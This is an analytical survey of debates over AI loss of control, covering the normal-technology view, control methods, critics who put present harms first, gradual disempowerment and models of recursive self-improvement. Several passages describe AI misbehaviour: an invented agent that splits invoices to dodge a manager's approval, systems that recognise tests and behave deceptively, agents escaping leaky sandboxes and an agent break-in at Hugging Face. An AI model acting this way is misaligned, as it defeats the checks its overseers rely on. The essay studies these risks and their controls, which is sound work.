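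Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a working method into a product. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours to outplay any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because errors on the road are harmful and safety limited how far engineers could expand each round.

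Adoption can lag even when a product exists. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows when a prediction would be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

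Slow adoption gives people time to find faults and respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators brought in circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also infer that the speed of AI research has little direct effect on the risks, because they expect harm to come mainly from deployment. Much of the later criticism is about this inference.

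### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. They consider AI another such tool, so they argue that an AI system should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people, and they call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

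"Incoherent" seems too strong. The Google DeepMind study discussed earlier gave the concept a definite meaning by comparing a system with experts limited to the technology of 2010, though Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this takes away the tools that make people powerful. Their better argument is that AI would seldom far outperform people who have its help. It already does in chess, where a player can hardly do better than accept the program's moves, but they think few real tasks are like this because extreme speed seldom matters. Where it does, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. In other tasks, such as predicting elections, they think chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit.

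Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the superintelligence debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the dream still shapes discussion. But I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and in any case an idea's origin is weak evidence about whether it is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry into two steps: rising capability may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may escape control. People who fear superintelligence usually see little hope of preventing the first step, so they try to align the system so that it will not use its power against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power that systems get. This approach is useful whether or not superintelligence is a coherent idea because, as Chin and colleagues point out, organisations can lose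 control to much weaker AI.

### Familiar controls

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the many methods of control that lie between trusting an aligned model to make safety decisions and having a person approve every action. Engineers already use most of these methods for other systems, but discussions of AI control often consider only the two extremes. If a person must approve every action, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the firm to lose out to a less careful competitor.

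The invented wholesaler from the first section, whose agent split large invoices to avoid a manager's approval, could use several of these controls. It could audit the agent on last year's invoices before letting it pay anyone, then monitor live payments for unusual patterns. It could apply the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access a task requires, by restricting the agent's bank login to paying listed suppliers. A circuit breaker could stop all payments once the day's total passed a limit. A fail-safe could leave invoices unpaid if the software crashed, and a one-day hold would let a clerk cancel a bad payment.

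Several of these methods come from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from that field to AI. The method models people, organisations and machines as one structure of controls, which helps those responsible for a system find what could make them lose control of it. AI safety research has added newer techniques, such as having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

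Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the path to adoption would filter out dangerous systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, which researchers call deceptive alignment, but they treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, better AI helps to detect deception, and the controls around the model provide further protection. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero.

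They expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its unit. They concede that market forces worked less well on social media, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one product. This exception matters for AI because customers can easily blame an agent that deletes their database but would find it much harder to blame any one supplier for a gradual loss of control.

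### Supervising as the human job

Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, but many factory workers now monitor and program machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift, with a growing share of human work spent specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. Even a self-driving truck would leave much of a trucker's job undone, including inspections, repairs, securing the load and keeping food cold. Firms will always be tempted to let AI do tasks from start to finish, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the extra errors will discourage this.

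*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much control humans would keep. It describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that chief executives could defer to on most or all big decisions. An executive who always follows such advice keeps the legal power to refuse it, but may lose the knowledge needed to tell when to refuse. If deferring gives firms an advantage, competition will push them to hand over the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to withhold.

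### Resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a defence that helps if AI stays controllable can make things worse if it doesn't, and vice versa. For example, publishing a model's weights lets more people study it and build defences with it, but nobody could recall those weights if the model proved uncontrollable. Since they don't expect experts to agree, they prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

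Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Governments would protect the free press and labour markets, hire technical experts, build early-warning systems, require reports of AI failures and shield whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help however AI develops. They also favour more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

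They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Researchers know very little about how attackers use AI, and the main incident database relies on what journalists happen to report. Governments could fund better research, tell researchers what evidence would help policymakers decide, and count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would require ever more intrusive surveillance. If enforcement worked, a handful of companies would control the technology and only their researchers could study it closely. One flaw could then expose every product built on the same model, much as worms spread through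 Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Central control also encourages developers to let models make safety decisions and to give them more personal data so they can judge users' intentions. They think this would give AI systems more of the power the policy was meant to deny them. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

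The argument about concentration is strongest against licences that leave only a few firms with the technology. It is weaker against a limit that binds every developer equally, which would be difficult to enforce. The argument also assumes that concentrated power is more dangerous than widely available AI, which people who expect superintelligence dispute.

### LeCun's argument about architecture

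LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and led AI research at Meta for 12 years, then left to found AMI Labs. In Paris in July 2026, he argued that language models are useful but will not reach real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). They handle sequences of symbols well, but he thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

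LeCun gave more of his reasoning in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A language model generates text by predicting the next likely word. He thinks this works well for programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. AMI Labs is trying to build his alternative, a world model, which is a system that learns physical laws and causes, predicts what its actions would do, and interacts with its surroundings.

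LeCun also says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents involving AI agents, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He said that the agents did what people had asked them to do and that their sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Unlike in his argument about architecture, here he blames the engineers, which means accepting that a system without what he considers real intelligence can break out of a badly built sandbox.

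In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and thinks current AI could not have managed alone. Yudkowsky drew a darker conclusion, saying that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his statement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

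The proof fits LeCun's view, since he expects language models to do well at mathematics. But AI research is largely mathematics and code. A system that cannot drive a van might still help researchers invent one that can, perhaps by finding the world model LeCun is looking for. He could reply that researchers would have to test such a model in the physical world, which takes time. His argument therefore gives reason to expect a longer wait, but less reassurance about what follows if he or anyone else succeeds.

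In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) doubts that the gaps in AI's abilities will last, even under present methods, because developers could pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI does badly and add the recordings to the next round of training. This could extend AI to many jobs, but it doesn't answer LeCun's point that a teenager needs so little practice.

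### Replies to the normal-technology view

Slow adoption by society does little to slow a developer that uses AI to build AI. The developer has each model before its customers do and can test new code at once, so its work resembles AlphaZero's games more than driving. Anthropic has warned in a stock-market filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and that they expected automation to keep growing gradually. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation. This concession undermines their earlier reason for setting aside the speed of AI research.

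A median forecast also does not rule out the worst cases. If 19 out of 20 possible futures looked like normal technology, the median would be normal, but an organisation would still have to decide what to do about the twentieth. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, calls for urgent work on alignment and governance because of how different AI *may* be. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has grounds for the figure of one in 20, but by their own definition a speculative risk might still be real. Resilience would help in some of the worst cases, but only if people were still able to respond.

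The third reply is that familiar safeguards may fail against a system that works around them. A fail-safe protects against broken parts, which do not look for a way around it. Least privilege is more robust because security engineers designed it with human attackers in mind. Requiring a system to prove itself first in less critical work is the most vulnerable safeguard, because a capable system may recognise the test. Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people cannot control what they cannot detect, and that detection has not kept pace with AI's abilities.

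Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They believe known methods would have prevented the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face, but they no longer think that applying old security methods will be enough as agents improve. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in control, which they think would achieve more than the same money spent on alignment. They still think control can keep pace, but their optimism now depends more on companies and governments paying for it.

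They also think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, the idea that AI's effects develop without sudden jumps. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes only from agents that people caught, so any that hid their tracks well would be missing from it.

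### Which predictions can be tested

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns against revising views about AI because of a single product release, as some readers did when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The same caution applies to a single proof or break-in. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are specific enough to test over a longer period.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
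|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events | AI clearly beats such teams on the same questions, over many events |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | AI does so in experiments where the people it persuades bear a real cost |
| AI will spread slowly in high-stakes tasks | Hospitals, courts or similar institutions quickly hand important decisions to it |
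| A growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI | Firms automate whole tasks and need fewer supervisors |

An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they have not settled how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or a forecaster's tendency to be overconfident. Whether a disputed result refutes the prediction could depend on that allowance.

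These tests also cover only some of the abilities that matter for loss of control. AI could be no better than people at predicting elections but still very good at breaking into computers. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

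## The case for putting present harms first, and the view that the two problems are one

The sceptics in the previous section doubt that AI will escape human control. Other critics, many of whom study how AI affects workers, minorities and the poor, object to how much attention the possibility gets. Their best-known statement responds to a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) call the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. The four, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, think the harms that matter come from companies already deploying such systems.

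### Harms that already have victims

Gebru and colleagues complain that the letter addressed none of these harms: companies exploit workers and take other people's data on a massive scale, synthetic text and images spread widely, and power becomes concentrated in a few hands. The people harmed include immigrants who face automated border checks, workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of generative models, and artists whose work companies take for profit. Gebru and colleagues want these people to have a say, and want laws that make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

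Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* adds wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers to the list of present harms. When police arrest the wrong man because software matched his face to a stranger's, he can describe what happened, researchers can count similar cases, and a court can decide who owes him compensation. None of this is possible for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If lawmakers' time is limited, the critics think it should go first to people who can show an injury and identify who caused it.

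Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, and compared them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The mathematical results of 2026 have since shown that comparison to be wrong. The harms they list don't depend on it, though, since a very capable system can also refuse someone a flat because of their race.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise that large can outweigh any present harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate because he thought people wouldn't coordinate well enough to solve climate change anyway, so AI offered the best chance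 of solving it.

The critics also think that such talk shifts blame from people to machines. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws on work from the 1990s by Helen Nissenbaum, who listed four reasons why computers make responsibility hard to trace: many people work on each system, software licences deny liability, people accept bugs as normal, and the computer is the easiest thing to blame. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender objects that awarding contracts almost certainly takes judgement, which voters elected the government to exercise. Blame can also fall on the nearest person, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, rather than on the company that built the system.

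This is a good reason to be careful with sentences like "the agent deleted the database", which leave out whoever gave the agent permission to delete things, but a weaker reason to stop studying what agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan study the same incidents and conclude that companies should be liable for them.

The last charge is that fear of superintelligence produces the regulation that AI companies prefer. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a business because it threatens profits only in a scenario where profits would no longer matter. Rules on discrimination or energy use would cost money now. The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about all-powerful AI encourage the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to whether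 to speed up or slow down.

The record is mixed on whether fears of extinction help AI companies get the rules they want. In 2023 AI executives made voluntary commitments at the White House, which Hanna and Bender call toothless. But the Center for AI Safety, which organised that year's public statement on the risk of extinction, also helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have made safety tests mandatory and developers legally liable. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) present the bill as a case of existential fears shaping policy, but it is a poor example of companies getting the rules they want. So is the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, which would outlaw what several AI companies are trying to build.

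### False, less urgent or distracting

Critics of the debate make three separate claims about the risk: that it is not real, that it is less urgent than present harms, and that discussing it draws attention away from those harms. Hanna and Bender make all three. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to arithmetic in which a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs anything that happens to people alive today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones, but said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. The US standards agency NIST also left speculative risks out of its guidance on generative AI.

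Whether the risk is real depends on the arguments in the earlier sections and on how actual systems behave. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers make the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, which loss of control does not require. The criticism of those papers is fair, but the search dates from September 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026, and it excluded work without peer review, including more carefully argued reports such as Carlsmith's.

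The distraction claim is about people and institutions, so its truth doesn't depend on whether AI will escape control. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the claim, urging readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Such claims were common in 2023, but few people who made them offered evidence.

### What the survey experiments found

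Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

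The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| How people rated immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines, earlier study | Effect in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
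| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are increases. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only the +0.18 increase is statistically significant. The one decrease, −0.42, comes very close to the usual threshold for significance and is the study's best evidence for distraction. It did not recur in the June study, which had a larger sample. People in every group of the June study also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

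*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is right, because people can rate themselves very worried about everything, but budgets and parliamentary time are limited. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased software, and the harm would then come from readers missing the dropped story. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. The experiments are good evidence that frightening people about the distant future doesn't make them stop caring about the present. They provide little evidence about legislators,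 foundations or company boards, who have to choose between priorities.

A smaller study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings of extinction mobilised them less than messages about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, people who fear loss of control have their own reason to talk about present harms.

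### Money and lawmakers' time

Loi and colleagues report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. This is evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Groups doing that work did not obviously lose funding when existential risk became prominent in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, an average of about $0.11 million a year under a 2021 award and about $0.44 million a year under an August 2023 award. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give over $200 million to efforts of this kind. These figures don't show what the foundations would have given if existential risk had not become prominent.

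The evidence on lawmakers is similar. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later co-led the Senate's forums on AI policy with three other senators. Loi and colleagues call this direct influence. The placement shows that people worried about existential risk gained access, but not which subjects, if any, they displaced. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the statement on extinction and dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk covered catastrophic dangers and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. The summit is still the critics' best example,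 because discussions of catastrophic risk took up places on a limited agenda that other harms could have had.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate, as both sides of this dispute usually assume. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power, that ends humanity or cripples it beyond recovery. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms that interact, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, lost trust and economic disruption. A society may survive each of these harms, but together they weaken its ability to absorb shocks until one it could once have handled causes an irreversible collapse.

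Engineers know a version of this mechanism from the theory of normal accidents, which Chin (2025) borrows in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. According to the theory, small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. In a supply chain with no spare stock, for example, a minor delay can spread until the whole chain stops.

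Loi and colleagues describe a similar route from the other side of the debate. Violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and countries that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misalignment, and suspect that researchers neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model. That would explain the neglect, but a long chain also has more steps that can fail. Carlsmith's six-step calculation shows how quickly doubts about individual steps lower the probability of the final outcome, and an accumulative forecast should be assessed in the same way.

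### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), named after their term for gradual loss of control, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one way the steps might connect. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, firms and governments will have less reason to consider what people want. Chin and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that the economy, culture and the state could drift away from human preferences independently. Kulveit and colleagues think the drifts would also reinforce one another, for instance when wealthy AI-run businesses pay for political influence and win laws that favour more automation. People could eventually lose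 their influence permanently.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some political scientists argue that governments that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens tend to give them less say. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so the outcome isn't automatic. Kulveit and colleagues identify a pressure, but nobody has measured how strong it is or how well laws and elections would limit it.

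### A bank that hands over its lending

An invented bank shows how the smaller losses might begin. It receives 1,000 applications for business loans each week, and 40 loan officers decide 25 each. It buys a model that scores the applications, and at first the officers only consult the scores. Defaults fall, so after a year the bank lets the model approve the 400 applications with the highest scores and refuse the 400 with the lowest, and keeps eight officers for the other 200. A year later an AI agent takes over those 200 and adjusts the cut-off every month to keep defaults below 2%, while two officers stay to answer complaints.

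A bank trains a lending model on its past loans, few of which went to the poorer half of the city. The model rejects a baker there who has sound accounts, and nobody at the bank can explain why. Gebru and colleagues want regulators to deal with this kind of harm first. The bank has also missed its own goal of lending to sound businesses, so it has lost a little control in the sense that Chin and colleagues use.

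Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for being in control, and the bank weakens each of them:

- *A working control loop.* An organisation has to sense what is happening, decide and intervene. The bank sees which borrowers default, but it never learns whether the baker would have repaid, so wrongful refusals don't appear in its figures.
- *Requisite variety*, meaning enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. If the model fails, two officers can decide 50 applications a week, and the other 950 wait.
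- *Aligned goals.* The agent keeps defaults low. The board also wants local businesses to grow, which requires some risky loans.
- *The ability to set and reset goals.* The board votes to lend more to young firms. None of the remaining staff knows how to judge a firm without a long record, so the board asks the agent to draft the policy.

The system is far below superintelligence and never resists anyone. Chin and colleagues also stress that losing control at one level need not mean losing it at another. The bank's directors could still cancel the contract and hire loan officers from a competitor, but this would be much harder if every competitor had made the same choices and almost no loan officers were left. A bank that went back to human judgement alone would then pay more for each decision than its rivals. Many firms making sensible savings could together create a situation that none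 of them could easily undo.

Bender's point about blame also applies here. Saying banks "lost control" makes it sound like an accident, when directors approved every step, shareholders kept the savings, and the baker never had any control.

### Is this only dependence on technology?

The obvious objection is that the bank depended on machines long before it bought the model. It hasn't calculated interest by hand for decades, and a week without computers would close it. If "loss of control" covers every technology that people would struggle to give up, it also covers electricity and tap water, and is no longer specific to AI. Chin and colleagues' broad definition is open to this objection. Under that definition, a manager could also record an ordinary supplier failure as loss of control and believe that the severe risk had been dealt with.

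Part of the answer is that the bank can check its interest calculations, because staff know what the right result is and a second program can confirm it. In lending, the bank has handed over the judgement of what counts as a good decision, and so has lost much of its ability to notice bad ones. But organisations have also long relied on lawyers and consultants whose advice they could not judge.

A better test is how hard the change would be to reverse. Training 38 new loan officers might take the bank a year and cost a few million dollars, which is painful but far short of the "extremely costly or impossible" recovery in Bengio and colleagues' definition. The bank has harmed the baker and made itself more dependent, but neither amounts to the severe risk. The severe risk would require the same dependence across so many institutions that none could reverse it, together with the reinforcing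 pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Accumulative risk is therefore a possible route from present harms to a catastrophe, but someone can accept that the harms are real and still doubt that they would lead to one.

The two problems also overlap only partly. Some safeguards help with both. A bank that can explain why it refuses loans, for example, treats applicants better and keeps more control of its own lending. But fair lending would not stop a far more capable system from escaping a developer's computers, nor would preventing that escape get the baker a loan.

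## How fast and how far AI capabilities are rising

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, which would leave people time to find faults and respond. Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within months once AI does all of that research. They disagree about how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Economists have a standard model for working this out.

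### The feedback model

Good's intelligence explosion can be written as an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability, so that doubling A halves the computing. In Jones's model

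improvements per year = effort^λ × A^(1 − β)

where λ is the return to research effort and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in step with A, because better software lets the developer run more AI researchers. Putting A in place of effort and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

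Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table is based on a β of 1 and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

| λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 7 months | 46 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 81 months |

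Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. The three cases look much alike early on. Two doublings take 22 months in the fastest case and 26 in the slowest, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. In the fastest case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 93 months. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, which no real quantity can follow for ever.

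Nobody has measured λ and β for research that AI does alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r = λ/β from recent trends. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and developers' staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, on the boundary. But the estimates of yearly efficiency gains that they list range from 1.5 to 10 times. With the same growth in effort, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

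AI does not yet do all the work of AI research either, which weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues account for this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without added people or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, which would be too low for the loop to sustain itself, though they think the gain has been rising.

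That conclusion is fragile, because if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold in the same formula falls to about 7%, which 9% exceeds. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, two of the economists call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Chips, experiments and ceilings

AI research also requires computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

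*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why limited computing power could stop the self-improvement loop. If thinking and computing power are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, self-improvement will peter out however clever the AI researchers become. If thinking can replace computing, for example by predicting which experiments would fail, the loop could continue. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to settle which is the case from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

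Progress could also come in spurts, because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. Each spurt would end at the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, once the parts that AI cannot improve made up most of the cost. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where it takes little effort to check results, so AI could get better at optimising software much faster than at most other work.

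### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released data on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that this predictive ability is the main source of the intelligence that other techniques then harness. He published the data partly to support shared safety limits based on it.

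OpenAI's published record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

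This jump could be the start of a feedback loop, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A company executive described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human work and then used chips it already had.

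Other evidence fits the catch-up account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they were nearly three years apart. A flat period like that makes any later progress look steep. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and its speed-up this year is less clear than OpenAI's, though the two companies use different test data. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, as some worry, and says OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Catching up and AI assistance could both have contributed, and the loss record does not show how much each did.

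Loss can fall faster without ability rising equally fast. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in its trend. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which would affect the indices but not the loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. The effect of this omission is clearer for models whose weights are public. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among such models with the same pretraining loss, Epoch index scores still rise about half as fast as they do for the best open models overall.

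The indices did speed up earlier, which Epoch AI dates to around the arrival of reasoning models. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. It came from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

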